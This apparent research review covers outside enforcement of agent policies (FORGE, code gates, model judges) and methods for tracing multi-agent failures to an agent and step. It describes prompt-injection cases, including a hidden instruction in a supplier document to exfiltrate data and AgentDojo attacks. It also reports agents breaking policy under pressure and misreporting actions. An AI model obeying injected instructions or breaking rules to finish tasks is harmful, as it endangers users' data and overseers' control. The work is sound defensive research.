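Researchers have compared agents that receive their rules only in a prompt with agents whose actions also pass through an outside check. In customer-service tests, these checks have usually increased the share of tasks that agents handle correctly. In a test with hostile instructions hidden in documents, outside checks cut successful attacks to below 1 per cent but also prevented some legitimate work. Most of these experiments involve a single agent, so there is less evidence about teams of agents.

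### How τ²-Bench measures adherence

Many of the experiments use τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline, an online shop or a telephone company. Another language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy in its prompt and tools that read or change a database. According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), the airline's policy, for example, allows a cancellation only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is for business class or the customer's insurance covers the reason.

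According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), some tasks require the agent to refuse a request, and others require it to make a particular change. In the telephone tasks, the agent also has to guide customers through steps on their own phones, which it cannot carry out for them.

After the conversation, software compares the database with the expected state. For some tasks, it also checks what the agent told the customer. If the agent cancels a ticket against the policy, the database doesn't match the expected state and the attempt fails.

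An agent that usually follows a rule may still break it once in every few conversations, so researchers repeat each task. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts, then

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. This estimates the probability that k attempts all succeed, and researchers average it over the tasks. For an agent that succeeds in three of four attempts, pass^1 is 0.75, pass^2 is 0.5 and pass^4 is 0. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, requires only one success in k attempts. It is less useful for judging reliability, because an agent serving a real customer normally gets one attempt.

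### What a check of the final state misses

An agent can fail an attempt without breaking a rule, for example by booking the wrong flight. It can also break a rule and still leave the database in the right state.

Palumbo and colleagues looked for such cases in 1,368 runs of the online-shop tasks without outside enforcement. The shop's policy requires the agent to verify the customer's identity before looking up products. In 17 runs the agent looked up products first, and 13 of these runs still received full marks. In three other runs, the agent broke the policy by changing a delivery address after changing the items in the order. All three received full marks because the final records were correct.

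Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, used GPT-5 to judge whole conversations from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. They counted a success only if the agent also followed the policy, described the policy correctly, reported data correctly, did what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27 and 78 per cent of the original successes failed at least one of these six conditions, depending on the model and the type of task. GPT-5's pass^4 in the shop tasks fell from 58 to 24 per cent.

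An agent would fail for quoting the wrong price as well as for taking a forbidden action, and forbidden actions made up only 35.1 per cent of the violations in GPT-5's successful airline conversations. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline conversations that the judge had rejected despite a successful result, and agreed with the judge in about 94 to 95 per cent of them. This suggests that the judge raised few false alarms, but it does not show how many violations it missed.

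### Agents with rules only in the prompt

Recent models follow the τ²-Bench policies well in some runs but not consistently. *Think Before You Act* (October 2026) tested eight models on the telephone tasks with the policy in the prompt and no outside check. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 99.1 per cent of the tasks at least once in three runs but only 74.6 per cent in all three. The paper does not report Opus 5.5 on the airline tasks, where Qwen3.8-27B did best, solving 74 per cent in all three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 72 per cent and GPT-4.1 solved 36 per cent.

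These figures depend heavily on the test set-up. Opus 4.6 solved only 39.5 per cent of the telephone tasks in all three runs, yet Palumbo and colleagues left those tasks out because the best published pass rate was already above 98 per cent. Prompts, simulated customers and scoring rules differ between papers, so comparisons of agents with and without a check are more reliable within a single paper.

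An agent may also understand a rule but break it because it lacks a relevant fact. In an example from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. Whether this is allowed may depend on identity records or permissions that are not in the prompt or any tool result. An outside check with access to that information could prevent a violation, but restating the policy in stronger words would not.

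### When several agents share one policy

*Beyond Goodhart's Law* introduces MAC-Bench, a benchmark that tests both single agents and teams. Its 4,128 scenarios were generated from 847 rules derived from data-protection laws, the EU AI Act and security standards. Every agent had the same "Compliance Charter" in its prompt. In the main tests, the person making the request claimed high authority and demanded quick results, which made breaking a rule the easier way to finish.

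The table shows results for GPT-4o in four frameworks. The compliance rate is 100 per cent minus the average share of applicable rules that the agents broke, weighted by severity, so it is not the percentage of runs without a violation.

| Framework | Organisation | Tasks completed | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | One agent | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| ChatDev | Team that debates decisions | 89.1% | 70.3% |
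| MetaGPT | Team with fixed roles and procedures | 91.8% | 65.7% |
| AutoGen | Hierarchical team | 96.8% | 38.5% |

The hierarchical team completed the most tasks but complied least with the policy. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* attributes this to "responsibility diffusion", in which each agent concentrates on its own part and none keeps track of the whole policy. This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect, because the frameworks also differ in their prompts and procedures. ChatDev's team complied almost as well as the single agent, so how a team works may matter more than the number of agents.

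Newer models did not do better in the hierarchical team. Claude 3 had the highest compliance rate of the twelve models tested, at 52.1 per cent, while GPT-5's rate was 35.2 per cent. These rates do not describe ordinary work, because the scenarios deliberately apply pressure. Without that pressure, GPT-4o's compliance rate was 98.5 per cent.

*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in twelve tasks where business goals conflict with safety guidelines. The tasks draw on enforcement actions by US federal agencies. El Yagoubi and colleagues found more mixed results, with teams leaking less private data than single agents in their final outputs but much more in their internal messages.

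### How FORGE checks an action

FORGE is a program by Palumbo and colleagues that checks agents' actions from outside. It works in four steps:

1. It records events, such as messages, tool calls and tool results.
2. It links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it, which produces a graph.
3. Before an action takes effect, it pauses the action and applies the company's rules to the graph, the action's details and the identity of the user.
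4. It either releases the action or blocks it and tells the agent why.

FORGE's graph, unlike the single path in Kaptein and colleagues' model, can represent agents working at the same time. It also separates events that may have influenced an action from events that only happened earlier.

Companies write the rules in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. Datalog rules can refer to themselves, which makes it possible to follow influence through any number of steps. For example, one rule marks untrusted input as tainted, and another marks any event that depends on a tainted event. A similar pair of rules tracks sensitive data. The rule that blocks an email is then short:

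Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).

The rule means that FORGE should block action a if a sends something outside the organisation and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. The table applies the rule to an agent that a user has asked to summarise a supplier's document containing a hidden instruction to send out internal data.

| Event | Depends on untrusted input | Depends on sensitive data |
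|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary | No | No |
| The agent requests the supplier's document | No | No |
| The file system returns the document | Yes | No |
| The agent requests a confidential file | Yes | No |
| The file system returns the confidential file | Yes | Yes |
| The agent tries to email an outside address | Yes | Yes, so FORGE blocks it |

FORGE can block the email without detecting that the hidden instruction is an attack. It would also block the email if the supplier's document were harmless, as long as the agent had read both files.

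This rule would not stop the courier email, because no untrusted input influenced it. FORGE could apply the company's approval rule across the team, because its graph includes messages between agents and so would connect the mail agent's email to the data agent's query.

FORGE builds the graph cautiously, treating everything a model writes as dependent on every message the model received. This can cause the same false alarms about harmless emails as Kaptein and colleagues' exfiltration policy. But unnecessary links are less dangerous than missing ones, which prevent the rules from taking the earlier event into account.

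Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that FORGE blocks every action its rules forbid if it has complete mediation and accurate records. This guarantee excludes network connections that FORGE does not monitor.

### FORGE on customer-service tasks

Palumbo and colleagues translated the airline and shop policies into Datalog and tested three models, with Claude Opus 4.5 playing the customer. The agents' prompts included the written policy in both conditions. Each condition had 1,968 trials (164 tasks, four attempts and three models), as the paper's appendix states, although the main text gives that figure as the number per model.

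| Model | Airline pass^4 without FORGE | Airline pass^4 with FORGE | Shop pass^4 without FORGE | Shop pass^4 with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.0% | 72.0% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.0% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76.0% | 68.0% | 74.6% | 77.2% |
| Average | 58.0% | 67.3% | 71.9% | 74.6% |

Gemini's decline on the airline tasks, from 38 solved to 34, probably has little to do with FORGE. FORGE blocked an action in only two of Gemini's 50 airline tasks, and Gemini did not solve either one in all four attempts, with or without FORGE. The whole decline came from tasks in which FORGE blocked nothing. FORGE also blocked nothing in four of the 14 airline tasks that GPT-5.2 gained. An eight-point change for one model can therefore be due to chance.

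The overall airline gain is more convincing. In the 33 combinations of model and task where FORGE blocked at least one action, the share that agents solved in all four attempts rose from 6.1 per cent without FORGE to 51.5 per cent with it. In the other 117 combinations, the share barely changed, from 72.6 to 71.8 per cent.

In the airline runs, 42 calls were blocked because the reservation did not qualify for cancellation, which was the most common reason. Agents also tried to add bags that customers had not requested. After a refusal, the agent could correct its mistake, and 52 of the 68 airline runs with a blocked action still succeeded. The average airline run's duration rose from 67.1 to 70.7 seconds, and its cost rose from $0.257 to $0.266.

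### FORGE in a team of agents

Palumbo and colleagues measured compliance in only one multi-agent system, MALADE, which uses five agents to assess whether a type of drug affects a health outcome. One agent retrieves drug labels from a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database. The policy allows it to do so only after it obtains approval through a special tool, and only for a user with the right role. The agent needs new approval each time another agent delegates a new task to it.

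The team answered three questions, including whether beta blockers reduce deaths after a heart attack, five times each with GPT-4.1. With the rule only in the prompt, none of the 15 runs complied, and the agents made 40 unauthorised requests to the FDA. With FORGE, all 15 runs complied. The team gave the correct answer every time in both conditions. FORGE increased the average run time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the average cost from $0.059 to $0.071, mainly because the agent had to obtain approval and try again after each refusal.

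FORGE clearly enforced the order of the steps. The experiment provides less evidence about the quality of supervision, because FORGE's refusal message includes an instruction to keep calling the approval tool until it succeeds. The policy also governs requests from only one of the five agents. A violation in this test would do little harm because the drug labels are public.

### Protection against attacks and its cost

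Palumbo and colleagues first tested FORGE against an attack similar to the one in the table above. An agent using GPT-4.1-mini sent secret data to an outsider in all five trials when only its prompt forbade this. It never did so under any of the three FORGE configurations tested. The agent completed a harmless email task every time.

A larger experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in an agent's tool results. The agent ran on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Each configuration went through five rounds of 97 ordinary tasks and 949 runs with an attack. In the results below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence that helped in every configuration.

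| Protection | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% | 5.93 s |
| Limited list of tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 6.40 s |
| FORGE with information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 10.18 s |
| FORGE with provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 7.70 s |

The information-flow policy comes from FIDES, the labelling system that Microsoft also offers. It stops an agent that has received untrusted text from taking consequential actions, even ones the user asked for. The provenance policy checks each action separately for whether the user requested that kind of action and whether the recipient or target came from the user or another trusted source. The agent completed almost twice as many ordinary tasks under the provenance policy as under the information-flow policy,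 with about the same protection.

Even so, the provenance policy reduced the completion rate on ordinary tasks by about 21 percentage points. Limiting the agent to tools that another model had selected for the task caused about half that reduction but let through more attacks. The better choice depends on how much harm an attack could do. A newer model might resist more attacks on its own and recover better from refusals, so these benefits and drawbacks may not apply to current agents.

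### Simple gates written in code

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested a simpler method on the airline tasks in July. They wrote four short checks, called deterministic gates, that read the proposed change and the database, then allow or reject the change. The gates use no language model and do not trace where information came from. One gate checks whether a reservation qualifies for cancellation.

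With GPT-4o mini as the agent, success in a single attempt rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. A second set of runs with three times as many attempts gave almost the same improvement. Pass^5, which measures success across repeated attempts, rose more, from 8.0 to 26.0 per cent. GPT-5.2's single-attempt success improved from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 points. Palumbo and colleagues' separately written rules raised the same model's single-attempt success from 63.0 to 77.5 per cent, which makes a real benefit more likely.

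Blocking actions can increase success here because the airline's tools accept forbidden changes without an error. In 78 per cent of GPT-4o mini's failures, the database was left wrong with no error message, so the agent had no reason to correct itself. A gate refuses the forbidden change, and the agent can respond to the refusal. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with gates solved it in all 16 attempts, while agents without them solved it at most once, because the gate relied on the booking record rather than the customer's claims.

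The online shop's tools already reject many forbidden changes, which leaves fewer silent mistakes to prevent. FORGE's smaller improvement on the shop tasks is consistent with this. When Reddy and colleagues added gates to eight shop tasks, success fell from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. They attribute much of the fall to a programming mistake in their gates.

A gate written in code can still be wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared the rejected changes with the benchmark's model solutions. The cancellation gate was right in all 161 cases, but the baggage gate was right in only two of 42, and success would have been higher without the baggage gate. Even after a correct refusal, the agent may not recover. In one task, the same gate refused the agent repeatedly, and the agent never found an acceptable solution.

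### A gate that combines code and a decision model

JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act*, uses code to check facts in the records and a model to answer questions about the conversation. Before the agent starts, a language model turns the policy into program code, yes-or-no questions and a formula that combines the answers. For a cancellation, one question is whether the customer explicitly confirmed it. A decision model called Kev answers the questions by returning a probability for each possible answer rather than writing text. JevAct treats an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5 per cent or less.

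If the code finds a violation or the answers do not satisfy the formula, the agent receives an explanation and can revise its action. After two revisions, however, the next proposal goes ahead unchecked, so JevAct gives the agent strong guidance but does not guarantee that it follows the policy.

On the telephone tasks, JevAct also checks whether the agent is giving up before it has tried every required step. The table shows the share of tasks each agent solved in all three runs.

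| Agent's model | Airline without JevAct | Airline with JevAct | Telephone without JevAct | Telephone with JevAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.0% | 46.0% | 11.4% | 17.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | – | 19.3% | 31.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.0% | 76.0% | 39.5% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 74.6% | 82.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48.0% | 44.0% | 28.1% | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42.0% | 50.0% | 28.9% | 51.8% |
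| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.0% | 76.0% | 57.9% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.0% | 66.0% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

All eight agents improved on the telephone tasks when GPT-4.1 played the simulated customer, but the gain disappeared when gpt-oss-120b played it instead. There are only 50 airline tasks, so a change of two points amounts to one task.

Some of the benefit may also come from giving the agent a second chance. In a separate airline test, simply asking gpt-oss-120b to reconsider every change raised its score from 32 to 42 per cent, as much as the full gate did. The same request hardly helped GPT-4.1, which improved only with the full gate.

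### Code or a model as the judge

In tests of JevAct on the airline tasks with GPT-4.1, code performed better than the decision model, Kev, when each was used alone. The success rate was 50.0 per cent without a gate, 57.1 per cent with Kev, 68.0 per cent with code and 72.0 per cent with both. Each configuration ran only once, so the four-point difference between code and the combination is uncertain.

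A model-based judge can still help with rules that depend on a conversation. In *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), a separate model read the policy and the whole conversation and could suggest corrections. On the airline tasks, pass^4 rose by 12 points for GPT 5.4, 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper also reports that the judge caught more violations, with fewer refusals, than checks that looked only at a tool call's arguments. Those checks are narrower than FORGE's rules, which can also search earlier messages, so the result does not show that a model is better than code in general.

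| | Checks in code | Model-based judges |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Rules that records can settle, such as booking dates, amounts and the order of steps | Also rules about meaning, such as whether a customer agreed to a change |
| Errors | The same mistake every time; the share of correct refusals ranged from 5 to 100 per cent between Reddy and colleagues' gates | Kev caught 32 of 101 incorrect changes and wrongly flagged 2 of 159 correct ones |
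| Cost | Less than a millisecond for a typical FORGE decision | $0.0003 to $0.0231 per task for the judges tested with JevAct |

Kev missed most of the incorrect changes in that test, partly because the questions it received were incomplete. They covered the company's policy but not everything the customer had requested, so even a model that answered every question correctly would have missed 42 of the 101 incorrect changes.

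For most companies, it makes sense to use code for rules that can be checked from records alone and a model for the rest. A model's approval should not be enough for an action that would be very harmful if the model were wrong.

### Translating the policy into rules

An outside check enforces the rules in its code, which may differ from the written policy. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate the airline policy into Datalog five times. They tested each translation in 15 runs on three tasks that they had not used to develop it. The hand-written rules succeeded in every run, while the translations had an average success rate of 89.3 per cent, ranging from 66.7 to 100 per cent.

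The worst translation failed one task in all five attempts because it blocked a legitimate cancellation. Under the original policy, the customer's reason for cancelling matters only if the right to cancel depends on insurance. Faulty translations required an acceptable reason for every cancellation, or required the customer's latest message to confirm it.

The translations had passed an earlier test by matching the decisions of a language-model judge on recorded conversations. But all three cancellations in the recordings the researchers examined were forbidden, so a rule that blocked every cancellation would also have passed. A company testing its rules needs examples of both permitted and forbidden actions.

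Both τ²-Bench policies tell agents to make only one tool call at a time, but the hand-written Datalog version left this rule out. The agents broke it in about a third of the airline turns in which they used tools, with or without FORGE.

### Rules about meaning, final answers and teams

Some rules are hard to express in code. One of Palumbo and colleagues' demonstrations used OpenClaw, a personal assistant that they divided into four agents. The agent that dealt with a man's manager asked his personal agent when he was free. The answer was allowed to include times but not the reasons he was busy, such as a medical appointment. FORGE used a language model to check whether the answer gave reasons, rejected the first version and accepted a rewritten one. The Datalog rule still blocks every answer the model flags, but the model may miss a cleverly worded reason.

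A check on tool calls also does not cover what an agent writes to its user. On AgentDojo, with the provenance policy and the repeated request, attacks had any effect in only ten of 4,745 runs. In those ten, the agent's final answer recommended a business chosen by the attacker, so there was no tool call for FORGE to stop.

*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) describes a system that serves several users with different permissions. It writes each user's reply separately, then checks the text and blocks any reply that contains a protected word or phrase the user may not see. The test found no leaks with any of four models, while the ordinary system protected the information in 92.6 per cent of cases with DeepSeek. However, the test searched for the same protected phrases as the system's own check, so a reply that revealed the information in other words would have passed both.

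Tests of outside enforcement on cooperating agents remain rare. The MALADE experiment has only 30 runs, and Fan and colleagues' separate reply writers do not pass work to one another. The OpenClaw demonstration comes closer to the courier example, because one agent holds private information and another tries to use it. Palumbo and colleagues describe how FORGE handles that case but do not measure how often it would let private information through.

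## Experiments on tracing a failure to an agent and a step

A language model that reads the trace of a failed run can identify the responsible agent in about two-thirds of cases or more, but the exact step in only a third to a half. These scores depend on how much the trace contains and on how "responsible" is defined, which differs between benchmarks.

### Why multi-agent runs fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied failed runs from seven frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 modes, which they call the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts helped label the traces. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, reports their agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The October 2025 version of the MAST paper covers 1,642 traces,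 but a language model labelled most of them, so its failure percentages partly reflect that model's judgement.

| Category | Examples of failure modes | Share of failures, earlier version | Share of failures, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification, repeating steps, losing the conversation history | About 42% | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Failing to ask for clarification, ignoring another agent's input | About 37% | 32.3% |
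| Task verification | Stopping too early, checking the result incorrectly | About 21% | 23.5% |

Adding a verifier does not help if it checks the wrong thing. In one example from Cemri and colleagues, ChatDev agents wrote a chess program and checked that the code compiled, but not that the program followed the rules of chess.

Later studies suggest that the mix of failures depends on the type of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined agents that have different owners and keep their information private. Three MAST failure modes, including the loss of a shared conversation history, do not arise there because no shared history exists. New failures occur instead, such as a team never discovering that one of its members has a capability the team needs. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) also worked with IBM Research to apply MAST to agents that handle IT incidents.

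Many failures in multi-agent teams are mistakes that a single agent could also make. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found 715 traces in which agents failed to retrieve the right evidence or connect it to the right question. In 300 traces, a relevant result was available but an agent ignored or did not share it.

MAST describes what kind of failure occurred in a run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that MAST does not provide a way to test whether a method can find the step where the failure began.

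### The attribution task and its two scores

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the responsible step through an imagined repair. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ^(i,t) be the same run after someone has corrected agent i's mistake at step t. The mistake is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts. Agent accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method's answer matches the human-labeled agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it matches the human-labeled step. Finding the step is harder because one agent may act dozens of times in a run.

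Zhang and colleagues' definition of a decisive error assumes that once the error is repaired, the later actions change so that they are correct too. Taken literally, this would make almost any early mistake decisive. In practice, their annotators read the log and chose the most serious mistake.

The task also assumes that an agent caused the failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs of tool-using agents and set 12 aside because the agents' behaviour was not the cause.

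### First results on Who&When

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs on general research questions. CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a new team for each question, produced 126 of them, each with at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team with an orchestrator and fixed roles, and can exceed 100 steps. CaptainAgent and its teams used a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labeling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run.

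The 2025 tests compared three ways of presenting a log to GPT-4o. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that contained the mistake. The table shows the results when GPT-4o did not have the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Short runs, agent | Short runs, step | Long runs, agent | Long runs, step |
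|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

On the short runs, all three methods were worse than chance at finding the step. They were more useful for spotting patterns across many runs, since all three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible.

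Part of the poor performance came from the prompts. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the annotators' instructions. In tests where GPT-4o was given the correct answer, these changes raised its step accuracy on the long runs from 6 to 24 per cent.

### TraceElephant and the effect of missing information

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21 per cent of Who&When's runs. In April 2026 they released TraceElephant, a benchmark with complete traces and software for rerunning the systems.

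TraceElephant has 220 failed runs: 85 from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-agent, which repairs software. SWE-agent is a single agent, but the benchmark treats its planning and tool-use modules as separate components. A fifth of the runs are therefore not multi-agent in the usual sense.

Three annotators labelled the runs in three rounds. They first worked independently and noted any doubts, then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, and finally reviewed samples of one another's labels. Agreement in the first round, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It is unclear how many runs these figures cover. Chen and colleagues write that they divided the runs among the annotators in that round, but agreement can be measured only on runs that at least two people labelled.

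In the default method, GPT-4o can list the outputs of all the steps and open the full record of any one of them. It also has the correct answer to the task or the results of the software tests. With full traces, it named the right agent in 65.9 per cent of runs and the right step in 30.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the trace:

| Information available | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
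|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata (agents' configuration and system design) | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither inputs nor metadata | 54% | 17% |

Without the correct answer or test results, the scores with full traces were 59.1 and 26.1 per cent.

Even complete traces did not help much in locating early mistakes in Magentic-One runs. Step accuracy was 8 per cent when the decisive step fell in the first third of a run, 19 per cent in the middle third and 52 per cent in the last. A bad plan may cause no visible problem until much later, whereas a late mistake often leaves an obvious contradiction nearby.

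Running the system again raised step accuracy to 33.3 per cent and agent accuracy to 66.7 per cent. GPT-4o first proposed up to three suspect steps and described what should have happened at each. The software then replayed the run, changed the input at a suspect step to steer the agent away from the mistake, and observed the next three steps. It stopped there because Chen and colleagues had found that many of these systems failed later even after a correction. The replay therefore tests whether a correction improves the agent's immediate behaviour, but it does not show whether the run would have succeeded.

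### What a trace must record

In the courier example, the company may want to know why the mail agent sent the customer table without approval. A log of outputs shows that the agent sent the email, and the agent's input shows whether it had received the approval condition. If it had, the agent ignored the rule; otherwise, the rule was lost before it reached the agent, which calls for a different remedy.

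TraceElephant's results suggest that a trace should include:

- the complete input to every model call, including the agent's instructions, the messages it could see and any text the software added;
- the agent's output;
- the name, parameters, result and status of every tool call;
- each agent's prompt and list of tools;
- the version of the code that decides which agent acts next.

Koch and Wellbrock's minimum evidence record requires less than this. It covers an action's authority, approval and effects, but not everything the agent read beforehand. A company that wants to explain failures as well as prove who approved an action needs both kinds of information.

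Chen and colleagues collected the inputs with a program that sits between the agents and the language model and copies every request and response. This avoids changing the agents' code, but the program can miss tool activity. For example, a script that an agent starts could take further actions without sending a request to the model. Replaying a run requires more information, such as the browsing history at each step. A company would also have to replace its mail server with a simulated one, or the replay could email the customer table again.

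Logging full inputs also puts more private information in the logs. The courier trace would contain the customers' addresses in the data agent's output and again in the inputs of the orchestrator and the mail agent. Chen and colleagues suggest replacing sensitive fields with redacted text or hashes. An investigator can use a hash to confirm that two agents received the same table, but cannot read the table from it.

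Some research still uses the older, less complete format. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, a paper from October 2026, discards TraceElephant's recorded inputs so that its runs match the format of those in Who&When. This makes the data sets easier to compare, but a company with complete traces might get better results than such tests suggest.

### How EMFA follows an error

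Suppose a user asks a team of agents when a bridge opened. The orchestrator passes the question to a research agent (step 1), which invents the year 1932 (step 2). A writing agent drafts the answer (step 3), a verifier approves it (step 4), and the orchestrator sends it to the user (step 5).

Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution (EMFA) tries to separate the origin of such an error from the steps that only repeat it. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) introduced it in October 2026. It works in five stages:

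1. It finds the step where the failure becomes visible, which is step 5 here.
2. It divides the log into subtasks and links each piece of information to the steps that use it. The year 1932 links steps 2, 3, 4 and 5.
3. It follows the links back from the visible failure. A language model then goes through the linked steps in order and marks where an error begins, spreads, changes or disappears. The model also looks separately for loops, in which agents keep repeating an action without making progress.
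4. It selects at most two suspect steps from the links and two from the loops.
5. For each suspect, a model judges whether correcting only that step would have led to success. If several corrections would have worked, EMFA applies rules about responsibility, for example to decide between the author of a bad plan and the agent that followed it.

In the bridge example, EMFA would probably choose step 2, because it gives priority to the earliest error that nobody corrected.

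Liao and colleagues tested EMFA on Who&When with GPT-4o and without the correct answers. The table compares EMFA with CHIEF, which had the best previous step accuracy. It also includes results from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) for three recent models that were simply asked to find the mistake.

| Method | Short runs, agent | Short runs, step | Long runs, agent | Long runs, step |
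|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF | 68.8% | 45.6% | 72.4% | 29.3% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, simple prompt | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, simple prompt | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, simple prompt | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

EMFA traced the failure to the right step in only two more of the 58 long runs than CHIEF did. The newer models did about as well as EMFA without any special method. This comparison is rough, because Zheng and colleagues' percentages imply that they used only 63 short runs and 28 long ones.

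Much of EMFA's performance comes from following how errors spread. Without that part, its step accuracy on long runs fell to 1.7 per cent. Removing the search for loops had a larger effect on short runs, where it cut step accuracy from 50.0 to 33.3 per cent. EMFA did worse with three newer open-weight models than with GPT-4o, reaching about 40 per cent step accuracy on short runs. Its prompts and rules may fit GPT-4o particularly well.

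DoVer, the system by Ma and colleagues, carries out its candidate repairs, which EMFA never does. It divides a run into attempts, each beginning with a new plan, and proposes a possible mistake in each. It then edits the plan or the orchestrator's instructions at that point and runs the system again. This rescued 18 per cent of failed attempts on one set of questions and 28 per cent on another, and confirmed or refuted between 30 and 60 per cent of the proposed explanations. Ma and colleagues found that different edits could each rescue the same task, so a successful repair does not prove that the failure had only one cause.

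### Finding the step in a model's internal activations

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether small models contain more information about the failing step than their answers show. They used seven open-weight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each step in a log, they recorded the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to identify the failing step from these activations.

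The probes found the right step more often than any of three prompting methods, for every model and on both short and long runs. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe's step accuracy on short runs was 47.6 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent for the best prompting method. On long runs, it was 28.6 per cent, compared with 7.1 per cent.

A second technique, grafting, is meant to get this information into the model's answer. It identifies attention heads (small components of the model) that tend to focus on the failing step, and uses their majority vote to adjust the heads that produce the answer. This raised the Qwen model's step accuracy to 30.2 per cent on short runs and 10.7 per cent on long ones.

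The probes had an advantage over the prompts because Zheng and colleagues trained them on labelled runs from the same benchmark. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) found that decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early, so a probe could gain accuracy partly by learning to guess early steps. Probing also requires access to a model's activations, which companies using commercial models such as Claude or GPT generally do not have.

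### One failure under two definitions

Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the research agent is responsible for the wrong bridge date because it took step 2. Correcting either step 2 or step 4 would have made the run succeed, and the definition selects the earlier step.

TraceElephant instead identifies the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake, the run is still recoverable until that agent misses it. The verifier is therefore responsible if its job was to check facts. The table shows how the result changes with the agents' duties when all five steps stay the same.

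| Who has to check facts? | Earliest step whose correction saves the run | TraceElephant's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the verifier checks only spelling | Research agent, step 2 | Research agent, step 2 |
| The verifier | Research agent, step 2 | Verifier, step 4 |
| The verifier and then the orchestrator | Research agent, step 2 | Orchestrator, step 5 |

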